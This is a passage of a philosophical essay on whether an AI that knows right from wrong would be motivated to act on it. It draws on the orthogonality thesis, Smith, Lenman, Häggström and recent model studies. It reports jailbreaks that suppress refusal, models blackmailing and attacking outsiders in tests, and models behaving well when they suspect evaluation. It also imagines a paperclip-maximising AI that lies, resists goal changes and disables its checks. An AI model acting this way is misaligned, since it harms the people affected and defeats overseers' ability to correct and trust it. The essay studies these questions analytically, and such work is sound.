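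The study also bears on Bedke's view that a state is a moral judgment only if one of its purposes is to motivate. Seven of the 14 models had learned only to predict text, and the other seven were versions of them further trained to follow instructions. Yu and colleagues found that the first group already had the moral directions and that the later training selectively altered them. Bedke would deny that the first group's verdicts are moral judgments. Whether the later training gave some of the same states a new purpose would depend on whether it rewarded the model for acting on them.

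*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) reports that a model's recognition that a request is harmful and its decision to refuse correspond to two different internal directions, which can be altered independently. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction made it treat innocent requests as harmful. Pushing it along the refusal direction made it refuse without changing whether it represented the request as harmful. Some of the tricks that people use to get forbidden answers also affected only refusal, so the model answered requests that it still represented as harmful.

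One part of the system classifies the request and another determines how the model responds, and someone can disable the second while leaving the first intact. This separation fits externalism very well. An AI that knows right from wrong and does not care might work this way, and it would be easy to build.

Hare would reply that "harmful" in these models may mean only "what the developers want refused". Companies train their models on large collections of requests that people have marked as harmful, so the direction could represent the company's standard. If so, a model that registered the standard without refusing would be making an inverted-commas judgment. Researchers can't settle this from activations alone, but the 60 disagreements between the unmoved AI and the public suggest a test. Researchers could look at requests that a company's rules class as harmful by mistake, and see whether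 the direction follows the rules or the actual harm.

Refusal is only one way a model might show concern about harm, and a model might also refuse out of habit, as a receptionist may refuse to give out a phone number without caring who gets it. A model that lost this habit might still be concerned about harm, and might show it by adding a warning or giving less useful help than it could. Conditional internalists can also treat a model that someone has tricked or altered much as they treat a person with brain damage.

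### Teaching a model to give advice

Training a model to give better moral advice can also change its own conduct, which would be unexpected if verdicts and motives were entirely separate. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that put the models themselves into fictional dilemmas. Training the models on cases like those in the test also improved their scores on it, but did not improve the results of separate audits of their behaviour.

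An internalist will find this natural. People who come to see why deceiving a friend is wrong usually become less willing to do it, without having to be taught the motive separately. Current models evidently differ from the paperclip maker, which could write excellent ethical advice for a million users, with nothing in its description to suggest that this would make it treat the hospital any better.

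Yet the experiment fits externalism at least as well. Some of the models that blackmailed the executive in 2025 had already said that blackmail was unethical. If the models that Kutasov and colleagues trained also knew such things were wrong, the training must have worked mainly by changing how much that knowledge affected their behavior, rather than by teaching it to them. Externalists hold that moral knowledge needs something more to affect what someone does. Good advice expresses concern for the people a decision will affect, and a model that learns to write it may pick up that concern along with the conclusions, without learning any new moral facts.

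The link is also uneven. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training in good conduct may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. A causal link created by training can be strong in one setting and weak in another. Under unconditional internalism, the link holds in every setting, so its defenders would have to say that a model stops making moral judgments partway through a long task, even though it would still give the same answers if asked. Conditional internalists could say that the model becomes irrational during the task, and the excuses make that description fairly plausible.

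### Imitation or competence

All of this assumes that the verdicts are the model's own. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas and colleagues (2026) point out that most tests check only whether a model gives appropriate moral answers. Moral competence, as they define it, also requires the model to give those answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A model trained on thousands of discussions of the trolley problem could reproduce a good answer without responding to any of those considerations.

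We can test whether a model judges competently or merely matches a case to others in its training data by changing the details of the case. Suppose a model's output is that it would be wrong to read a colleague's diary because of her privacy. A competent judge would change this verdict if we added that the colleague had published the diary, but not if we changed only the colour of the cover. A model that merely matches cases may keep its verdict after the first change or alter it after the second, particularly when the case is unlike anything in its training data.

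Some earlier studies found signs of imitation. Yu and colleagues cite work by Simmons on "moral mimicry", in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. They also cite work by Nunes and colleagues on "moral hypocrisy", a gap between the abstract principles that models endorse and their verdicts on particular cases. A model that defends a policy with one set of values to a conservative and another to a liberal is a good example of Hare's inverted-commas speaker, because its answers match what people of a certain kind would say. Such a model might have no settled moral judgment, in which case its apparent hypocrisy would not be a conflict between its judgment and its motives.

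Imitation could also explain why a model says one thing and does another. When someone asks a model directly about harm to a software maintainer, it has learned to reply as a thoughtful assistant would. In the middle of a hacking contest, it has learned to continue as a determined contestant would. If the model is only continuing each text in the appropriate style, the assistant's disapproval and the contestant's ruthlessness need not belong to a single agent that knows better and doesn't care. If this explanation is right, small changes in wording should have large effects. Anthropic found that models often answered a general question such as "What's going on?" differently from a pointed one about the real internet, and the gap that AISI found also shrank when the researchers changed the question.

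The explanation has limits, however. Mythos 5 seemed to be pursuing a goal. It took more than 1,300 actions between deciding to publish its package and publishing it, and when its plans failed, it tried one approach after another. Its conduct during the task was much steadier than its account of what it was doing, so if either was an imitation, it was more likely the account.

A model's lack of competence at moral judgment would not show that it was reporting other people's opinions. People make moral judgments out of habit and change their tone to suit their listeners, and we don't usually conclude that they have no moral views. Models may judge well in some cases and poorly in others.

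### What would it pay to do right?

An amoralist, a weak-willed agent and an imitator can all fail to act on the moral judgments they state. To tell them apart, we need to measure how strongly an agent is motivated to act on a judgment, and one natural measure is how much it will give up to do so.

Suppose a model can finish a job in two ways, one of which crashes a stranger's website. Researchers first make the two ways equally quick and certain to work. This is a version of Eggers's choice between two buttons, and only a model unmoved by the harm should have no preference. The researchers then make the harmless way 1% slower, then 5%, then 20%, and so on. The unmoved model switches to the harmful way at the first step. If another model switches only when the harmless way is 20% slower, avoiding the harm is worth roughly a 20% delay to it.

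In the hacking exercises, harming someone often looked like the only way to finish the task, so avoiding harm meant giving up the task. A model that refuses to make such a large sacrifice may still make a smaller one. In some runs, after Mythos 5 learned that its original route for uploading its package was real, it looked for a simulated one. This suggests that it would accept at least some delay to avoid harm.

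How much a model gives up to avoid crashing the website can also reveal its motive. In one variation, the website's owner has agreed to the crash as part of a test. A model that was trying to avoid wrongdoing should now stop giving anything up to prevent the crash. In another, crashing the site would hurt nobody, but the instructions contain a pointless rule against it. If the model gives up as much to obey this rule as it did to protect the stranger, obedience is probably the motive in both cases. AISI's "DO NOT ATTACK" result makes this comparison particularly worth running on Mythos 5.

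In a case of weakness of will, the amount a model will give up to do what it judges right should fall during the task while its verdict stays the same. For example, it might accept a 20% delay at the beginning but only a 1% delay after ten hours of work. If its verdict also changes, as Mythos 5's often did, the model is deceiving itself or has made a mistake. The amount an imitator will give up should depend on the part it is playing. It might accept a long delay when the instructions read like a story about a conscientious engineer, but only a short one when they read like a hacking contest.

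It would be strange for a model that was only imitating moral concern to make the same large sacrifice for it in every setting. A moral opinion is easy to imitate because it takes only words, but an agent that reliably gives up things it wants in order to do right is motivated to do right, however it came to be that way. The method works only if the model wants something. Progress on its task is a reasonable candidate, given how long Mythos 5 persisted with its plan.

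Counting an AI's misdeeds is much less informative than also examining its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 hardly ever did, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that practical obstacles stood in the way. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if someone removed the obstacles, even though its count is the same as Opus 5.5's.

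Even a model's reasons are hard to trust when it suspects a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of runs, while the newer and better-behaved Anthropic models raised it far more often. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they had recognised the test. An unmoved AI would also behave well whenever being caught would leave it with fewer paperclips, and it would accept a 20% delay to look as if it cared. To find out what a model will give up to do right, researchers therefore have to convince it that nobody is watching, and results from the newest models suggest this is getting harder.

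## Would knowing right from wrong make a superintelligence good?

Testing an AI's motives gets harder as the AI gets better at spotting tests, so it would be a relief to learn that a sufficiently intelligent machine was bound to behave well. Socrates thought that nobody who really knows what is right fails to do it, and a superintelligence would presumably know. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, discussed an argument of this kind as one of four challenges to the standard account of what an advanced AI would want. In Dung's reconstruction, it goes roughly as follows:

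1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who judges that an act is wrong is motivated not to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated not to do wrong.

The third premise is essential. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines that morality consists of the Ten Commandments and that an AI built to win at the board game Go knows this. The AI agrees that killing all humans would break the commandments, replies "so what", and goes ahead, because living humans could stop it from winning. Only some form of internalism would rule out that reply.

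Häggström calls this set of premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that they are all true. But he admits that if they were, they would defeat most of his case for expecting the paperclip maker to keep its goal. He argues that if the AI considered whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it could judge "better" only by the number of paperclips, and its present goal would nearly always score highest. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such a clever machine couldn't rise above this narrow view. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a true paperclip maker, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier to do. He later conceded that this answer is slightly circular, since it assumes that an AI can have a fixed final goal, which is what the argument denies.

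The premises have respectable support among philosophers. Dung reports that in the PhilPapers survey, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% favoured internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung expects realists to be more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower. The survey had no question on whether we can know moral truths, but he thinks few philosophers now deny that we can.

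The forum post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* defends a looser form of the argument. It claims that intelligence tends to bring true beliefs, including true moral beliefs, and that moral beliefs constrain an agent's final goals. It concludes that superintelligent agents are very likely to be moral. An externalist would question the second claim, because externalists hold that an agent can believe an act is wrong without being motivated to avoid it.

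### Where the argument fails

If externalism is true, the argument fails at the premise that moral judgments motivate. The superintelligence could know every moral truth and have no desire to act on any of them.

Unconditional internalists accept that premise, but Dung replies that this does not make the argument succeed, because their view only tells us what counts as a moral judgment. Similarly, nothing counts as an antidote unless it counteracts a poison, but this gives us no reason to think an unlabelled bottle contains one. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, unconditional internalism implies only that it never judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting."

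The mistake is in the premise that a superintelligence would know the moral truths, because "know" is ambiguous. If it means being able to answer any moral question correctly, a superintelligence would presumably know them, but unconditional internalists don't say that everyone with this ability is motivated. If it means making true moral judgments, motivation would follow, but we would no longer have any reason to think that intelligence is enough for moral knowledge.

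If making a moral judgment is partly a matter of being motivated, it is not a purely intellectual task. A superintelligence, which by definition does better than people at virtually every intellectual task, might then make no moral judgments. We could refuse to call such a machine a superintelligence, but that would not make the paperclip maker any less able to get hold of the ventilators.

Dung's reply works less well against philosophers who, like McDowell, think that anyone who sees a moral truth clearly will be motivated by it. Bostrom anticipated this view. He writes that even if some moral facts necessarily motivate anyone who fully understands them, an agent might plan perfectly while lacking a faculty needed to fully understand them. Someone with no sense of humour might likewise become very good at predicting which jokes will make an audience laugh.

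Bostrom adds that the orthogonality thesis does not depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate. Even if a moral belief could motivate an AI by itself, a much stronger desire for paperclips might outweigh it. Or the most powerful planning systems might be so unlike us that they have nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires.

Because a stronger desire can win, the argument's conclusion is also weaker than it looks. Häggström notes that, to make us safe, internalism would have to compel the AI to act on what it knows, whereas unconditional internalism guarantees only some motivation. Even so, a faint reluctance to kill might be enough to save us from an AI that could mine other solar systems, because such an AI would lose very little by leaving the Earth alone. The same reluctance would be less likely to save the hospital early on, when the ventilators were the only metal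 within reach.

Conditional internalism holds that moral judgments motivate agents who meet a certain condition, so its implications for a superintelligence depend on what the condition is. If the condition is being psychologically normal, intelligence doesn't imply that an AI will meet it. If it is being virtuous, we would already have to know that the AI was good. In both cases the claim is too narrow to apply to the AI. But Smith's condition is practical rationality, and it is much less obvious that a superintelligence could fail to be rational.

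### Would all rational minds want the same things?

Smith analyses rightness in terms of what we would all want if we were fully rational. If his analysis is correct and some acts really are right, then a fully rational AI wants what every other fully rational agent wants. It would want the patients to live even if it never thought about ethics. So if superintelligence includes full practical rationality, a superintelligence that knows right from wrong and does not care is impossible.

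Intelligence in Bostrom's sense doesn't require this kind of rationality, so the orthogonality thesis is safe as he states it. But an AI that kept improving its own reasoning might also remove any irrationality in its desires, and we don't know what it would then want.

In *The Moral Problem*, Smith claims that all fully rational agents would converge on the same basic desires. To show why this must be true of every possible agent, he imagines a world in which everyone happens to want only as much pleasure as possible. Its inhabitants would agree, but only by accident. Everyone in another world might want something else, and if agreement within a world were enough, right and wrong would differ between the two. Agreement among human beings is therefore not enough to make morality objective, so Smith's claim has to cover paperclip makers too.

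Smith expected convergence to come through argument. When people discuss ethics, they change their beliefs about what is worth wanting, and if their minds are coherent, their desires change too. He thought people's views would grow closer as religious influence declined and they got better at critical thinking, and that perfect reasoners would agree completely.

*Michael Smith and the Daleks* (Lenman 1999) tests this claim on the Daleks, villains from the television series *Doctor Who* who want above all to conquer new territory and exterminate everyone who isn't a Dalek. They are brilliant logicians and superb chess players, and they pursue their aims ingeniously. Lenman thinks they are as rational as can be, which is why they are so dangerous. We have no reason to expect that further reflection would lead them to share our view of extermination.

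If Smith says that the Daleks must be irrational, Lenman asks what Smith means by "rational". If it means little more than being consistent, the Daleks are rational, and consistency alone is very unlikely to make them give up killing. If it means something richer, Smith may be able to show that rational agents don't exterminate people, but only because he has already put a good deal of morality into the word. The paperclip maker is likewise rational in the first sense and irrational in the second, and it strips the hospital in either case.

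Smith argues that moral disagreement makes sense only if we expect convergence. If two people disagree about whether an act is right, at least one of them is mistaken, and he takes this to mean that reasoning could in principle expose the mistake. Lenman replies that people can disagree about whether a gallery should buy a Turner or a Pollock without supposing that perfect reasoners would make the same choice, and that we can disagree with the Daleks in the same way.

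Lenman added in 1999 that we were unlikely ever to meet a Dalek, so it hardly mattered what we could say to one. A paperclip maker would be similar enough to a Dalek to make this less reassuring. But his main point about justification still applies. A police officer has to be able to justify an arrest to the courts and the public, but not necessarily to the person arrested. Similarly, if engineers had to shut down a paperclip maker, they would not need reasons that it would accept.

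Smith now agrees that his original defence of convergence failed. He illustrates the problem with two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each considers the other's arguments carefully and tries to make his own beliefs and desires fit together, but Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, roughly someone who judges actions by principles that people could agree to live under. At most one of them is right, so at most one reasoned from good starting points. But we can't say whose starting points were good without first knowing what is worth wanting, and we were supposed to learn that from what ideal reasoners agree on. Smith had tried to exclude bad reasoners by accusing them of groupthink or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he couldn't say what these faults were without assuming which conclusions were correct.

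His new argument begins with what an agent is. Some kinds of thing have a built-in standard of success. A good parasite, for example, feeds effectively on its host. Smith thinks agents are also such a kind, because an agent is something that works out how to satisfy its desires and acts accordingly. The best possible agent would reliably do what it had most reason to do, whatever situation it faced.

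Smith argues that if the best possible agent needed only accurate beliefs, self-control and coherent desires, whatever those desires were for, its success would be rather fragile. It might want something different next year and undo this year's work, or do something now that left it unable to act later. Other agents might get in its way. These failures would be less likely if all agents had two further desires. One is for everyone to be able to learn how to get what they want and to get it. The other is not to interfere with anyone's use of that ability, unless that use itself interferes with others. Smith concludes that ideal agents all want to help and not to interfere, and are otherwise free to want whatever they like.

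On this view, an ideal agent could love paperclips, but it would not take people's ventilators to get them. This convergence is much narrower than the one Smith originally claimed, and more plausible, since it allows for most of the differences between people. He acknowledges that his argument leaves the two desires and their relative weights very vague. He also defers showing that no other account of an ideal agent does better.

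The argument is least persuasive for an agent with overwhelming power. The paperclip maker has strong reason to protect its goal from change, so its later self is unlikely to undo its work. And if it is much stronger than everyone else, our goodwill adds little to its chances of success. Smith would say its success is still fragile, because in slightly different circumstances someone else would be stronger. But the greater its lead, the more circumstances would have to differ for someone else to be stronger.

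Even if Smith is right about ideal agents, the paperclip maker need not become one. It could accept that it falls short of the standard for agents and keep making paperclips, since that is its goal. Smith also holds that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. A superintelligence living among humans could not meet that condition just by thinking harder.

Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that anyone who rejects the orthogonality thesis for a particular goal must claim that a society with vast resources and a strong motive to build an efficient AI with that goal would fail even if it had a million years to try. Smith's theory gives us no reason to believe this about the goal of making paperclips. He can say that the engineers would succeed and that the resulting machine would be open to rational criticism. His theory is therefore compatible with the orthogonality thesis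 and doesn't remove the danger.

Convergence might not be good for us. Lenman observes that if all rational agents must end up with the same values, some of them will have to change their minds a great deal, and we can't be sure it would be the Daleks. He thinks that if reason turned out to require extermination, we would stop caring what reason required. Häggström mentions a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which the true morality is to produce as much pleasure as possible. An AI that acted on it might convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the AI would leave us the Milky Way and convert the other galaxies. But an AI whose moral knowledge compelled it to act might refuse to compromise.

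### Can intelligence develop without morality?

Other critics of the orthogonality thesis focus on the meaning of "intelligence". Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that people who fear a superintelligence use the word in two senses. A machine would need general intelligence, the flexible kind that people have, to escape our control. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end.

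Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways of carrying out orders, with a general, who keeps asking which battles matter and may lose one to win the war. An adult playing chess with a child may also remember that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon then imagine a much better version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which realises that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. They think it would be arbitrary to suppose that the machine could think of this but could not think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

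Dung accepts that a superintelligence could have both thoughts, but argues that it would usually have no motive to revise its goal in response. Similarly, someone who wants her football team to win has a reason to avoid becoming a supporter of the other side, since she might then help defeat her own team. The army general fits his view better than Müller and Cannon's, because she reconsiders her battles in order to win the war, and she could do this superbly without ever asking whether her side ought to win.

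Häggström replies to them differently. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because it isn't. He argues that the Go player would similarly reject the claim that killing everyone has "negative utility", because it would take this to mean that killing everyone leads to fewer wins. But if the phrase means that killing everyone is morally bad, the unmoved AI accepts the claim and is still indifferent, so Dung's reply is better for this case.

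People sometimes revise their most basic goals, as Müller and Cannon stress. Dung suggests that our final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is doubtful, since hunger strikers can refuse food for a cause until they die. His other suggestion, that humans and AI systems may simply differ, seems better. A person has many competing desires, and reflection can strengthen one at the expense of another. The paperclip maker has only one final goal, so it has no competing goal for reflection to strengthen.

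Müller and Cannon ask whether an AI could have moral insight without moral motivation, and whether an AI without motivation would be dangerous. A machine that had no motivation at all might well be harmless, but the paperclip maker lacks only moral motivation. Müller and Cannon do accept that a highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could cause very great damage if people designed or used it badly.

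Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, makes an argument that is harder to answer because it concerns how minds become intelligent. He suggests that the ability to respond well to evidence and the ability to respond well to ethical considerations may have a common root. If so, engineers could not remove the second from a highly intelligent system without damaging the first.

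Railton's main model is the human infant. A baby has to rely on its eyes and ears before it has any evidence that they are reliable, or it would never get any evidence. It also has to trust other people before it knows which ones deserve trust. Toddlers spontaneously try to help a stranger who is failing at a task, and they share what they gain from working with someone else. A two-year-old is about as good as a chimpanzee at solving problems alone, but children can cooperate in ways that even adult chimpanzees can't, which lets them draw on what earlier generations learned. He concludes that cooperation is part of what makes us intelligent.

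He adds that psychopaths tend to have trouble with attention, impulse control and foreseeing what will happen to them. Manipulative people can do very well by exploiting a community that shares knowledge, but a different sort of person has to build it. Similarly, self-driving cars would learn much faster if they pooled their data than if each kept its own to gain an advantage.

Dung replies that Railton doesn't claim that a superintelligence must be moral, and that the orthogonality thesis allows moral reasoning and intelligence to develop together because it only requires goals to be independent of intelligence. This reply is incomplete because Railton's toddlers both understand that a stranger needs help and are disposed to give it, and that disposition looks like motivation.

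A better reply is that an AI can cooperate without caring about everyone. A thousand copies of the paperclip maker could pool all their data and trust each other completely, because they would all want the same thing. They would be an excellent research community, but none of them would care about the patients. If the copies needed human help for a while, they could cooperate with us too, but Armstrong notes that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating when that no longer served the AI's purpose. And understanding other people's needs is as useful to a swindler as to a nurse. Railton gives us some reason to hope, but no guarantee, that an AI that learned by working with people would come to care about them.

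The evidence from clever people is inconclusive. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Armstrong's examples of brilliant people who did evil include the physicist Philipp Lenard, who supported them, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme. Even if intelligence does make human beings somewhat better, it might do so only by helping them act on concerns they already have, since they all start with much the same nature.

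Dung also gives a positive argument for the orthogonality thesis, based on how engineers build AI. In reinforcement learning, a system tries various actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself to get more. Engineers choose the function that calculates the reward, and the same method can train the system to do well by almost any function they choose. Some systems trained to play video games learned that they could collect rewards indefinitely by moving in circles, and became very good at that instead of playing as intended. The training method made these systems good at pursuing the aim the reward function gave them, even though that aim was pointless.

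This is good evidence about games, but a superintelligence would need much broader abilities. Dung leaves open whether engineers could produce these with any reward function, and he notes that the argument may not apply to systems trained in other ways. Railton might say that only rewards for cooperation would produce them. A system may also come to pursue something other than its reward. An AI rewarded for the number of paperclips in a box might end up wanting full boxes, whatever was in them. This possibility weakens the hope that training will make machines good, because even a reward for good behaviour might produce some other goal.

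### Teaching, changing and trusting the machine

Suppose engineers discover that they have built the unmoved AI while they can still change it. Teaching it more ethics would not help if either Brink or Hare is right. If Brink is right, the AI already gets every answer right and lacks only a desire. If Hare is right, more lessons would only give it more information about other people's standards.

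Smith's description implies that the AI has failed to grasp what wrongness is. This seems more hopeful, because engineers could try to teach it that if it were fully rational, it would want the hospital left alone. But the AI could already write an excellent paper on Smith's theory. To convince it, the engineers would need a good argument that rational agents converge in what they want, and if there is one, a superintelligence would probably find it before they did.

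Teaching may do more for current language models, whose conduct has sometimes improved after training in moral advice. But training changes the numbers that determine everything a model does, so it can alter what the model pursues as well as what it knows. A lecture that only gave the paperclip maker information would not change what it pursues.

The engineers would therefore have to change what the AI wants. Internalists might describe this as giving it the ability to make moral judgments, and externalists as giving it a desire to act on the judgments it already made. In practice, engineers of either view would keep working until the AI's judgment about the ventilators affected what it did with them.

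In discussing self-control, Smith suggests one way this might work. He imagines an agent that pinches itself whenever it notices that it doesn't most want to do what it believes it has most reason to do. The pain brings its desires into line. Smith allows that the pinch could be a reflex, so it need not depend on any prior wish to be rational. Engineers might similarly build a mechanism that sharply reduces the appeal of any plan the AI classifies as wrong. It would work equally well whether the classification was a real moral judgment or a report of other people's judgments.

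But if the AI still wanted paperclips above all, it would have a reason to disable the mechanism or find an excuse to classify its plans differently. Bostrom describes how it could be more cooperative if one of its final goals were to become an agent motivated by certain values, such as compassion. It would then want the engineers to succeed.

Without a goal of that kind, the AI would resist any change that led to fewer paperclips, so the engineers would have to act before it was powerful enough to stop them. Häggström describes an exception, in which a still more powerful AI orders the paperclip maker to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The stronger AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it can find if it refuses, and promises to maintain a heap of 100 million billion paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip maker works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips,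 so it rewrites its goal. Humans could make such an offer only while they were still stronger than the machine.

How we describe the AI could also affect whether anyone looks for the problem. Someone who believes that moral judgments always motivate might hear the AI condemn the stripping of the hospital and conclude that the AI is safe. But by the internalist's own standard, we have to establish that the AI is motivated before we can say that it has made a moral judgment. An externalist is less likely to make this mistake, because she never expected knowing the right answer to guarantee wanting to act on it. Armstrong concludes that designers have to give an AI good goals deliberately, since high intelligence won't supply them.

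Dung, like Lenman, thinks amoralists might be excellent advisers. Brink and Smith can both accept that we could learn moral truths from an AI that was unmoved by them, whether or not it fully understood them. If the AI were only reporting public opinion, as the simplest reading of Hare's account suggests, we could learn from it what people think but not whether they are right.

However, an adviser can know the right answer and not give it. The AI has no moral objection to lying, so it will tell the truth only when that leads to at least as many paperclips as lying would. If a hospital manager asks whether it would be wrong to scrap some old ventilators, the AI has a reason to say no, because the metal could be made into paperclips. She should treat its answer like a recommendation from a salesman who may know the product better than anyone else in the shop but earns a commission if she buys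 it.

A good record would not remove this worry. The AI could give honest advice for years so that it would be believed the one time a lie would get it a lot of wire. The manager can protect herself by asking for its reasons and checking them. If it says a patient will suffocate without a particular machine, a nurse can tell her whether that is true. But people would most want a superintelligence's help with moral questions they can't answer themselves, and on those questions they might not be able to tell a good reason from a clever excuse.
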